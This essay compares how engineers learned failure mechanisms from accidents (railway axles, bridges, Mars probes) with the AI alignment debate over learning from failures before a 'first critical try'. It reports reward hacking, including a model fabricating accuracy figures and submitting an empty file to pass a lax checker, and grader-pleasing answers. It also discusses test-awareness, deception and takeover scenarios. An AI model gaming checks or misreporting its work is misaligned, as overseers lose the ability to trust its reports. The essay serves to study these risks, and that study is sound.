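# How engineering learned failure mechanisms from accidents, and whether AI can do the same

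## What it means to know how something fails

A failure mechanism is the process by which a thing comes to fail, such as the rusting of a pipe or the slow growth of a crack in a metal part. Engineers discovered many of the important ones only after things had failed. Steam boilers burst, railway axles snapped and the Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air before anyone could explain what had been happening inside the metal or calculate when it would happen again. Published design and inspection rules now contain most of what engineers learned from those accidents. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) understand the failures of their own systems much less well, and researchers disagree about whether developers can learn in the same way. To judge that disagreement, we need to be precise about what engineers know when they know how a thing fails.

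### One broken axle

In March 1843 the Scottish engineer William John Macquorn Rankine, in *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals*, described five railway axles from a collection that had broken after two to four years of running. Each had broken at the corner where the journal, the narrower end that turns in the bearing, meets the thicker body. The broken faces showed a smooth, regular crack all round the neck, about half an inch deep on average. The crack had grown inwards from the surface until too little sound iron remained in the middle to withstand the shocks of the track.

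When one of these axles snapped, the failure mode was the break itself, which a person at the trackside could have seen. The standard international vocabulary, set out for students in reliability engineer Marvin Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, defines a failure mode as "the way a failure is observed on a failed item". The failure mechanism is the physical, chemical or other process that led to the failure. Here it was fatigue, in which a crack grows a little with each repeated load, though each load is too small to break the metal alone. The failure cause is the set of circumstances in design, manufacture or use that led to the failure. For the axles, Rankine blamed the abrupt corner and a method of manufacture that left the fibres of the iron running straight into the body of the axle instead of following the surface round the bend.

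The cause of an accident is different from the mechanism of failure. In May 1842 a train bound for Paris crashed at Meudon because its leading locomotive broke an axle, and at least 55 passengers died, according to Kiel University's *Fatigue*. The broken axle explains why that train crashed, but a railway can't use that explanation to predict which of its other axles will break next. For that it needs the mechanism, which applies to every axle with a sharp corner, including those that have not broken yet.

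Engineers do not always keep these terms apart. *Equipment failure*, from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, lists corrosion as a failure mode. Rausand calls this wrong, because corrosion is a process and does not describe a lost function. The distinction matters because an axle can snap from fatigue or from a single overload, and a railway that knows only that the axle snapped cannot tell whether to round the axle's corners or run lighter trains.

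### Four stages of knowledge

Knowledge of a mechanism comes in degrees. Four stages mark how far it has got:

1. Explained: somebody has an account of one accident that fits the evidence.
2. Reproduced: somebody can make the failure happen at will.
3. Predicted: engineers can calculate from some measurable quantity, such as the length of a crack or the number of loads, when the failure will come.
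4. Prevented by rule: a rule of design or inspection stops the failure, and people who know nothing of the original accident can follow it.

People can easily produce plausible explanations for a failure without knowing which one is right. Henry Petroski (2007), in *Why Things Break*, calls failure analyses "hypotheses heaped on hypotheses", and gives the example of the railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, which collapsed under a train in 1847, killing five people. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, insisted that the train had left the rails and struck the girder sideways. The inquest jury decided that the girder was too weak for fast trains. Another hypothesis was that the bridge failed because the railway had just added five inches of ballast to the deck. In recent decades most engineers preferred a theory of twisting and buckling, until Peter Lewis of the Open University proposed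 a fatigue crack that started at a decorative moulding. Part of the girder was lost in the river, so nobody can settle the question by examining it.

A wrong explanation can also last a long time. Most engineers of Rankine's day believed that use slowly turned the fibrous texture of iron into weaker crystals. Rankine's five axles were still fibrous at the break, which was strong evidence against this theory, but Petroski recounts that the theory remained the conventional wisdom for the rest of the century.

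Reproducing a failure does not guarantee that the experimenter has understood it. After the Dee collapse, a royal commission repeatedly loaded full-sized cast-iron girders and confirmed that repetition weakened them. Yet its 1849 report described the breaks as "crystalline", which fitted the mistaken theory. Rankine had reported an experiment on axles made with a large curve in the shoulder at one end and the ordinary shape at the other. The curved ends withstood five to eight hammer blows, while the ordinary ends broke at the first. The test compared the two shapes under shock, but it did not reproduce a crack growing slowly over three years of running.

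Rankine could tell a railway where an axle would crack, but not after how many miles. He recommended the curved shoulder anyway, so the stages need not happen in order. A rule without a number behind it may well save lives, but nobody can say how large the curve has to be, or how heavy trains can get before it is no longer enough. In this report, a mechanism is characterised once engineers know it well enough to predict when it will occur, which means stage three, or stage four where the rule rests on such a prediction. A characterised mechanism can still cause accidents. Petroski mentions a German high-speed train accident in 1998 that killed about a hundred people, which investigators attributed to metal fatigue.

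### Why a trained model is a different kind of machine

The designer of an axle chooses its diameter, its iron and the shape of its corners, and records them in a drawing. If the axle breaks, an investigator can compare the pieces with the drawing. Conventional software has something similar in the code that a programmer wrote. No such document exists for the behaviour of a modern AI model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants.

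The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make an AI model. They begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Over weeks or months, the developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. In a later phase, called post-training, they often apply reinforcement learning, which uses a score to reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't. People write the training procedure and choose the data, but the final weights determine the behaviour. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, likewise explains that its researchers design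 the rules of training "but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

A railway inspector who has read Rankine knows to look at the corner of an axle. There is no similar list of parts that might fail in an ordinary neural network, because each unit connects to thousands of others and most units appear to do several unrelated jobs at once. The OpenAI researchers traced one small behaviour, closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, to a handful of connections. When they deleted those connections, the behaviour failed. But they had first trained a model far smaller than the leading ones, with nearly all its weights set to zero, and large parts of even that model remained unexplained.

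The investigator of an AI failure is better off in one respect, because the developer keeps every weight of the model, can copy it exactly, and can run the same request through it a thousand times. The Dee girder broke once, and part of it disappeared. For AI, reproducing a failure may turn out to be easier than explaining it, whereas for most Victorian engineers roughly the reverse was true.

### Alignment and reward hacking

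Alignment is the work of getting a trained AI system to pursue what its developers intend. The difficulty starts with the score. Nobody can feed an intention into a training procedure, so developers use a stand-in for it: the ratings of human judges, the ratings of another AI model, or an automatic check such as a test that a program must pass. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this in symbols. Let r* be the true value of an output to the developers, which they cannot measure, and r̃ the score that training actually raises. The two differ by a gap,

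Δ = r* − r̃.

Early in training, outputs with a higher r̃ are mostly better, so the gap does little harm. Strong training then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the examples used to build the score. For these outputs, r̃ can keep rising while r* falls. Wang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score also loses information. A flawed checker can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark, and training on that mark doesn't favor the proof.

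Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal by means the developers did not intend. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case, in which a program trained on a boat-racing game pursued the reward signal at the expense of other measures of success. For *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman gave AI models multi-step computer tasks that contained shortcuts. One task was to prepare some data, train a small prediction program on it, and submit the program with three figures for its accuracy. The automatic checker confirmed only that the three figures were there and that a program file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, read the checker's code, made up three plausible figures and saved an empty file. The submission passed, and only a separate recalculation on hidden data exposed it.

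The failure mode here is a false report of finished work. Training against an imperfect score is a plausible cause, but that explanation is about as general as "axles wear out with use". The mechanism would be whatever process in the weights leads from a lax checker to an empty file. Thaman's experiment recorded what the models did and wrote, so it reveals little about that process.

In Thaman's tests of 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero to 13.9 percent. The highest rate was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose post-training consisted of reinforcement learning. A sibling model with the same design and initial training had a rate of 0.6 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning was the cause but doesn't prove it, because the whole of the post-training differed between the two. Thaman also closed off the shortcuts, for instance by putting the checker's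 own files out of reach, and exploits fell by 88 percent with no loss of honest successes. This is a useful design rule, but like Rankine's curved shoulder, it has no prediction behind it. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate on one set of tasks is not a fixed property of a model like the breaking strength of an iron bar.

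In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported on findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news for users, but it doesn't show that anyone could have calculated the improvement beforehand or could say what would reverse it.

An OpenAI study of July 2026 tried to measure how sensitive a model is to what a grader supposedly likes. In one example, reported by Zhong (2026) in the Chinese news article *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 after finding leftover data that described the grader as rewarding even numbers. To measure this sensitivity, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said the grader preferred a neutral habit of coding style, and the other's said it preferred the opposite.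 Both copies then did identical tasks, and the researchers compared how often the habit appeared. They repeated this with versions of the model saved at successive points in its reinforcement learning. The difference grew as training went on when the documents set a grader against some other authority, but stayed near zero when they set users against developers.

Researchers can produce this failure tendency on demand and plot it against the amount of training, which puts it at stage two and partly at stage three. They cannot yet use it to predict when, or at what threshold, a particular failure will occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the same shortfall across the field and calls it an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real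 use, a problem engineers did not face when testing axles.

### Whether AI can take the same route

Engineering often reached stage four only after many accidents. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, write that the earliest axle accidents prompted the research into fatigue, which produced a "phenomenological" understanding, one that describes how the metal behaves without deriving that behavior from more basic principles. This understanding was useful, but it came after accidents that harmed passengers. Can the field of advanced AI also learn how its systems fail from accidents?

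The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI developers to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error, much as other engineers have; a reader quotes him in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). Yudkowsky argues there that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) able to kill everyone would allow only one attempt, because no correction or second try could follow its failure. Steven Byrnes takes a third position, that developers must find the failure mechanisms before an accident. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he calls deep understanding and quantitative testing the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time.

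These three answers are partly compatible, but they differ on questions that evidence can address. The historical record shows what accidents taught engineers and how many years and deaths each lesson took. If most lessons took many years and deaths, the case for learning as one goes looks weaker for a technology that changes every few months. The record also shows whether anyone ever characterised a mechanism without waiting for an accident, and the hope of finding mechanisms first depends on that. Whether investigators can explain an AI failure the way Rankine explained a cracked journal is a question about present research.

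Another consideration is transfer, the degree to which a lesson from one system holds for a later, stronger one. Few people in the dispute deny that developers learn something from the failures of weaker models, but commenters on Yudkowsky's essay repeatedly argue about whether they learn enough. For axles, the answer depended on how far engineers' knowledge had advanced. An engineer with only a list of past breakages has to run a heavier train to find out whether the old axle will hold, while one with a formula can calculate it beforehand.

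## The view that AI can be made safe by learning from its failures

Several AI researchers think developers can learn enough from the failures of weaker systems to make much stronger ones safe. Christiano and others mostly accept that there may be a "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI system that could kill or permanently disempower humanity if its goals were wrong. But they dispute the claim that developers will know very little by then.

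Their argument needs five premises:

1. Failures come early: weaker AI systems show the important kinds of failure before anyone builds a system able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Failures are survivable: people can repair the damage and try again.
3. People see the failures.
4. People understand them.
5. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.

All five premises have to hold. People can't learn from a failure they don't notice, and they can draw the wrong lesson from one for decades, as did those who thought axles broke because the iron had crystallised. Defenders of the view differ in which premises they rely on, and most admit that at least one is uncertain.

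### Learning before the critical try

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replies to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complains that Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to work on, and standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a model's internals.

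He also expects failures to appear early, because developers keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so a safety method never has to keep working through one drastic jump from a weak system to a very strong one. He doubts that an AI system could easily hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win, because training selects for systems that do impressive things and against any that hold back. By the time a system can do something dangerous, people will have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive.

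This argument is good for abilities but weaker for goals. Christiano himself grants that, above some level of capability, systems with a wide range of motives would behave well in training because doing so preserves their influence. Developers could therefore understand a system's abilities without knowing what it would do with more power.

Yudkowsky had argued that an AI system might deliberately look aligned, which would hide its other faults. Christiano answers that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, supported this in a comment on Christiano's essay, arguing that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct the problem. The DeepSeek model's made-up accuracy figures are roughly the kind of easily caught deception Marks had in mind, and researchers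 can now study them. But the period of clumsy deception might be short, and if developers penalise only the lies they catch, they may end up with a model that still tells lies they can't detect.

Marks restated his view in 2026, in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. At each level of AI capability, he thinks, there is some probability of a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover, and work done with weaker systems can lower it substantially. That work includes research on alignment, making the world harder to attack, and getting the weaker systems to do useful research themselves. If pₖ is the probability of catastrophe at level k, given that humanity has come through the earlier levels, the chance of coming through all n levels is

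S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Marks gives no figures, but suppose there are ten levels with a 5 percent risk at each. S is then about 60 percent. If preparation cuts each risk to 1 percent, S rises to about 90 percent. Marks says that how far preparation can cut the risk depends on how much time developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use it, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. He therefore relies most on lessons carrying over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and treats how much carries over as an open, quantitative question. Yudkowsky answers that experiments on an AI system too weak to kill anyone take place under conditions too different from the ones that matter.

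In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith examines the idea of a critical try, which he links to the first point at which AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. Before then, he writes, "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures", for instance by catching AI systems trying to take over. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. Apollo 10, for example, flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months before Apollo 11 landed.

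Carlsmith's essay also shows that whether a failure is survivable depends on the world as well as on the AI system. If one system escapes its developer's control while people and other systems hold most of the power, people can contain it and learn from it. They may have recovered if a second system escapes six months later, but they may not have if it escapes within days. Carlsmith thinks society could plausibly prevent any single AI system from ever being able to take over. He finds it much harder to see how to prevent a group of them from being able to, since people would probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others.

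He admits that low-stakes settings may not teach developers enough about an AI system's motives. He treats this as a separate question from whether there is a first critical try, and he does not try to answer it. An AI system might mislead or otherwise work against the people studying it, a problem NASA did not face when it studied the landing site on the moon. Developers also might not know when the critical try was happening.

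Christiano's own doubts are mainly about whether people will act on what they learn. He writes that humanity usually solves technical problems after having its failures "thrown in our face", but that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He also doesn't expect a "fire alarm" that convinces everyone of the danger. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but doesn't make the science much harder. The distinction is fair, but it would not reassure a safety engineer much, because a known fault can still kill people if nobody fixes it.

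Christiano also thinks the step from AI with a large impact on the world to a world transformed beyond recognition is more likely to take years than decades, and might take months. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40 percent chance to a slow take-off, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. If this second-hand report is right, the best-known defender of learning from experiment thinks a slow take-off is less likely than not.

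### What the Wright brothers learned by flying

Orville and Wilbur Wright had to fly an aeroplane to learn how to control one. The theory of their day was often wrong and too incomplete to guide them, and they had to discover dangers such as the tail spin before they could avoid them. Nobody could derive safe flight from theory, so it seems unreasonable to demand that AI be made safe that way.

The Wrights tried to make their failures survivable, though. Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer, had lost control of his glider, fallen and broken his neck, so they worked on control with gliders for years before they fitted a motor. Sometimes they flew the glider like a kite from the ground. When they went up themselves, they flew low over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. They also built a wind tunnel and replaced the published aerodynamic tables with their own measurements. Their rival Samuel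 Langley, who had more money and a head start, put power ahead of control, and his last machine crashed into the water.

So the Wrights did have to fly, but they learned much of what they needed from kites, gliders and a wind tunnel, where mistakes did little harm. This supports Christiano's programme of toy models and experiments better than it supports releasing an AI system to see what happens. The Wrights' tests did not prevent all serious accidents. Orville crashed during an early demonstration, badly injuring himself and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Commercial flying became safe only over the following decades.

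The comparison with engineering is weakest in assuming that lessons from tests carry over to real use. Air flows over a wing the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so the Wrights could apply their wind tunnel results to a real aircraft. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Flying was also obviously dangerous, but the dangers of some technologies are harder to see. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands because they did not know the rays were harmful, and many eventually had their hands amputated. This failure came early and did not end the use of X-rays, but the technicians could not see the harm while it was happening. A chatbot that slowly worsened its users' judgement might be more like the X-ray machine than the glider.

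### Borrowing the practice of other engineers

Joshua Achiam is more confident than Christiano that existing engineering methods would be enough. He has a degree in aerospace engineering, joined OpenAI as a research scientist in 2017, and is now its Chief Futurist, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of his statements in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. In March 2021 Achiam wrote that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices common in other engineering professions. They would have to identify hazards, decide which matter most, and publish the analysis in a form others can follow. He called the rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made.

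In a 2022 post that Byrnes quotes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he imagined that this would involve a specification hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use. By 2023 he was asking how to stop an AI system from making financial decisions that risk massive losses, how to limit the resources it can use for its own retraining, and how to keep it from swaying politics. For each area, he wanted developers to build datasets and safety constraints that they could turn into training objectives. He thought this would be far more useful than asking general questions such as how to detect power-seeking, because businesses would give AI systems power anyway.

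Other industries offer some support for this view. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* finds three principles common to aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity: redundancy, continuous monitoring so that people can notice deviations and recover from them, and standards that change as evidence accumulates. About two-thirds of the AI safety papers it surveys propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, so much of the field already works in roughly the way Achiam recommends. A commenter on Byrnes's essay says that AI companies already write very long specifications for how their chatbots should handle requests, including those for medical advice or help with a bioweapon, and that they lengthen these specifications as the models improve.

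Achiam relies heavily on failures being survivable, since a specification with error tolerances makes sense only if some errors are tolerable. He considers a "hard take-off", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very fast, extremely unlikely and "largely ruled out on physical grounds". In *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (August 2026), a conversation with Theo Jaffee, he still thought that the biggest changes might arrive gradually. But he accepts that AI could contribute to human extinction, and concedes that nobody knows how many of an AI system's possible goals would lead it to seek power as a means to an end. That uncertainty matters for his proposal because engineers set tolerances for parts that may break, and a system seeking power might look for gaps in the specification, which is a different problem.

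Mowshowitz agrees that ordinary safety practice is necessary but doubts that it is enough, except perhaps by showing developers that they need to stop. Byrnes objects that nobody could write the specification for an AI system that founds and runs companies, since its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Achiam's proposal looks sound for a system that answers medical questions, but a hazard list for a system that invents its own tasks would contain only hazards that people had already imagined or suffered.

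### Release in steps, and resilience

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable systems instead of developing a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. The company says this lets it learn from real use what laboratory tests miss, and gives people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes are lower. According to Particle.news's *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*, OpenAI has also called for empirical alignment research, an option to slow development, and an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity and building codes.

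OpenAI has since used the option to slow down. In 2026 it paused training of its model Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI saw the failures before release and acted on them, which is how learning from failures is supposed to work. But this doesn't show that OpenAI knew the mechanism behind the failures, or that two weeks were enough to find it.

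Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, place less weight on developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI changes the world only when people turn new methods into applications and those applications spread, which happens slowly enough to give society time to correct mistakes. They recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, without having to predict exactly what. Resilience requires less understanding of failures than Achiam's specification does, just as a fire brigade can save a house without knowing what started the fire. But it works only if failures are survivable and slow enough to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of fast take-off, and they say that they are stating a worldview, not answering every counterargument.

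Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, restated the case in the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026). Fire burned cities to the ground before there were hydrants, fire departments and building codes, and electricity killed workers and bystanders before there were insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing. "There is no way to align fire", he told Heath in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, adding that people have to be resilient to the outcomes. The example is less reassuring than he intends, because a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike fire, could study the safeguards against it.

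Zaremba himself says the critical difference is speed. He writes that resilience to fire took millennia to develop and resilience to electricity took decades, but resilience to AI has to develop within years. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. If a similar code for AI also took fifteen years, it could easily arrive after the transformation that Christiano expects to take only a few years.

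## The view that some AI failures would allow no second attempt

Plenty of people survived fires and electric shocks and could write safety codes afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a badly aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) might leave no survivors. His essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* has drawn more than a hundred comments, many of them critical. It begins with three older projects whose planners believed they had prepared for mistakes.

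### Three projects with one attempt each

NASA launched the Mars probe Viking 1 in 1975, and its lander worked on the planet's surface for six years. Nobody could repair it there, so engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent an update meant to keep the lander's aging battery from draining too far. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive instructions, including one to undo the update, and NASA never regained contact.

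Viking's radio link let NASA fix many faults from Earth, but not a fault in the link itself. Yudkowsky compares the link to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold the aeroplane up without making it weightless. Developers who plan to correct an artificial superintelligence after switching it on have a similar problem, because they can't correct a fault that makes the system resist correction. Viking is weak evidence that some faults are impossible to foresee, though. One commenter asked why a test on a replica had not caught the mistake, and another answered that the engineers were short of time because a completely flat battery would have permanently disabled the lander.

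The loss of Mars Observer is harder to dismiss. NASA spent $813 million on the spacecraft over the eight years from approval to launch in September 1992. It lost contact eleven months later, three days before the spacecraft should have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine came back into use. NASA had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. Statistical guarantees did not help either, because they hold only if the tests sample the same conditions as the flight.

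The case also poses a problem for efforts to make AI safe by finding failure mechanisms in advance. Chemists knew what happens when fuel meets oxidiser, but NASA didn't know that this valve would leak for this long in these conditions. It still can't be sure, because it can't reach the wreck.

Yudkowsky's last case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. The French army had learned from the First World War and gave the forts underground railways and air conditioning. It defended the forested Ardennes more lightly because it expected a German force to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would leave time to bring up troops. War games had suggested that the Germans might come that way. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes faster than the French could respond, and France fell.

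Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to argue that France had many chances to defend itself because a war consists of many battles and losing one soldier doesn't lose the country. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. The invasion of France was gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but nobody could rebuild the defences between battalions. He gives the same reply to people who expect AI to improve gradually, or who expect several ASIs to keep one another in check, because if the whole arrangement fails, nobody can try another.

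The historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections* (2021) that fortresses could also steer an attack by closing off some routes, and that France built them for this purpose before both world wars. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that the French wanted the Germans to come through Belgium, where the French army would meet them in one decisive battle. On this account, the forts steered the attack as planned, but the army lost the battle. France still had only one chance to get the whole plan right, so this correction to the history does little to weaken the argument.

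A bigger difference is that other people survived all three failures. NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 with spare copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments, and the Allies liberated France in 1944. Yudkowsky accepts that losing a probe was irretrievable only for the people who had staked their work on it. If an ASI killed everyone, nobody would be left to help or try again.

### Why safe experiments leave a gap

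Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't depend on these stories, is that "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". Developers need a method that keeps people safe from an AI system able to kill everyone, but they can test it only on systems that couldn't kill everyone if the method failed. However much they test it, the method will eventually have to work in conditions the tests didn't cover.

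The gap is harder to close when an AI system can tell a test from real use. Yudkowsky points out that lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because even a thief has good reason to repay the ten. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asks readers to imagine space capsule software with a setting that records whether a flight is a test. Other parts of this imagined program depend on the setting in ways the engineers can't read.

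It follows logically that there is a gap between the experiments and the real situation, but not that the gap is large. Yudkowsky thinks it is obviously larger than the gap between NASA's test chambers and space. He argues that NASA understood conditions in space far better than anyone understands the thinking of today's AI models, let alone an ASI.

Yudkowsky also thinks people misunderstand why space engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt. They work extremely carefully, but they also choose projects that ought to work for well-understood reasons. An aerospace engineer could not use NASA's procedures to make a safe, contagious virus that reverses ageing, because nobody has a sound design to check. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of ASI. He denies ever having wanted developers to work from pure theory, and says that mathematics cannot prove an AI system safe.

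### Problems that nobody sees

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a sudden catastrophe. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this process works, since companies already have good reason to fix the faults they notice. He therefore thinks safety researchers should concentrate on situations where the process fails.

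The loop can fail because people hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. Some fix the errors, but it is easier to make the program fail silently, and over time the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect, because it rewards both good answers and answers whose faults the human judges overlook. The DeepSeek model's empty file is a small example. A separate check exposed it, so developers can still find hidden faults if they keep some measurements out of training.

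One critic objected that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so how well the loop works is a matter of degree. More research on feedback might then be enough to avert disaster. Wentworth replied that such cases are rare, because ordinary product development will fix easily noticed faults without help from safety researchers. He puts the probability that the loop fails for human-level AI close to 1. His examples show convincingly how it could fail, but they can't justify a probability that high.

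People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI model designs a cheap, working fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. If asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, the model would answer truthfully, but the plans spread around the world before anyone asks. Getting an AI model to suggest the questions helps only if people can check its answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. If one adviser told him the powder would explode and another that it would let him see distant enemies, he would have no easy way to tell who was right.

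Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly while slowly poisoning the public. A laboratory test would have needed decades and a large population to reveal the harm. The example is only partly fair, because five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts soon warned of slower harm from exhaust fumes. Petrol companies still kept adding lead for decades. This supports Christiano's worry that people will see a problem and not act on it better than it supports Wentworth's argument.

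### Learning something and learning enough

Much of the argument in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is about whether Yudkowsky's critics have understood him. Christiano's complaint was about whether developers can learn anything before the critical try, and a commenter replies that the question was always whether they can learn enough. Similarly, if Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

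NASA lost Mars Observer even though it had learned a great deal from earlier probes. Without that knowledge, the mission would probably have failed much sooner. Similarly, someone can believe both that experiments on today's AI models are very valuable and that they will not make an ASI safe.

But the distinction doesn't show which side is right. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research says in the comments that the disagreement is about how much will transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that the essay doesn't establish how much will. Another commenter suggests picturing a curve that relates the chance of success to how closely the critical try resembles earlier ones. An optimist thinks a fair resemblance gives developers a good chance, while Yudkowsky thinks one important difference is probably enough to ruin that chance.

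*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* supports Christiano's argument from gradual progress with an example: the methods that aligned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, do not have to work on GPT-5.4. A commenter replies that incremental progress does not remove the final danger, comparing it to a householder who keeps adding walls and locks while the thief keeps getting cleverer. Small steps also help only if the early ones reveal something about the later ones. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a nuclear bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not make the full-sized test safer unless somebody knew how the risk changes with the size of the explosion. Likewise, a small increase in ability from one AI model to the next might be enough to make a takeover possible.

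### What the analogies leave open

Byrnes also points out that Germany had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked. Every war is a single attempt for both sides, and one side often wins, because it only has to make fewer mistakes than the other. So a single attempt does not by itself make failure likely. The difficulty of the task and the difference between the tests and the real conditions matter more. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that aligning an ASI is very hard, but thinks the essay hardly discusses why.

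Another commenter asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover would also have only one chance. It might be able to try again if people failed to notice the first attempt, or if it had already copied itself somewhere out of reach, so humanity would have to stop every attempt.

Space projects also have a mixed record on first attempts. A former aerospace engineer writes in the comments that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites often built by students, never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 percent, partly because teams could buy parts that had already flown on other satellites, so a team's first satellite was not entirely a first attempt.

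Several commenters say that the analogies prove only that a problem can be extremely hard despite earlier experience, gradual progress and careful testing. Yudkowsky holds the much stronger view that developers using anything like present methods would almost certainly fail. A defender replies that he argues for this elsewhere and that the essay is only about irretrievability. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it means the three cases don't support his more important claim.

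Some alignment failures would also be recoverable. A commenter argues that the danger comes from systems that scheme to take power, while people could survive and correct one that merely cheats on its tasks or pursues a muddled goal. On this view, it matters a great deal how likely a misaligned system is to scheme, and the three cases provide no evidence of that likelihood.

What counts as having one attempt is unclear. One commenter asks whether every threat of extinction qualifies, since extinction is always permanent. Another answers that an attempt is critical when making it is likely to prevent any further attempt. For example, people with time to send several missions to deflect an asteroid face a deadline but can learn from the first mission's failure, whereas people who build a shield close to Earth find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives.

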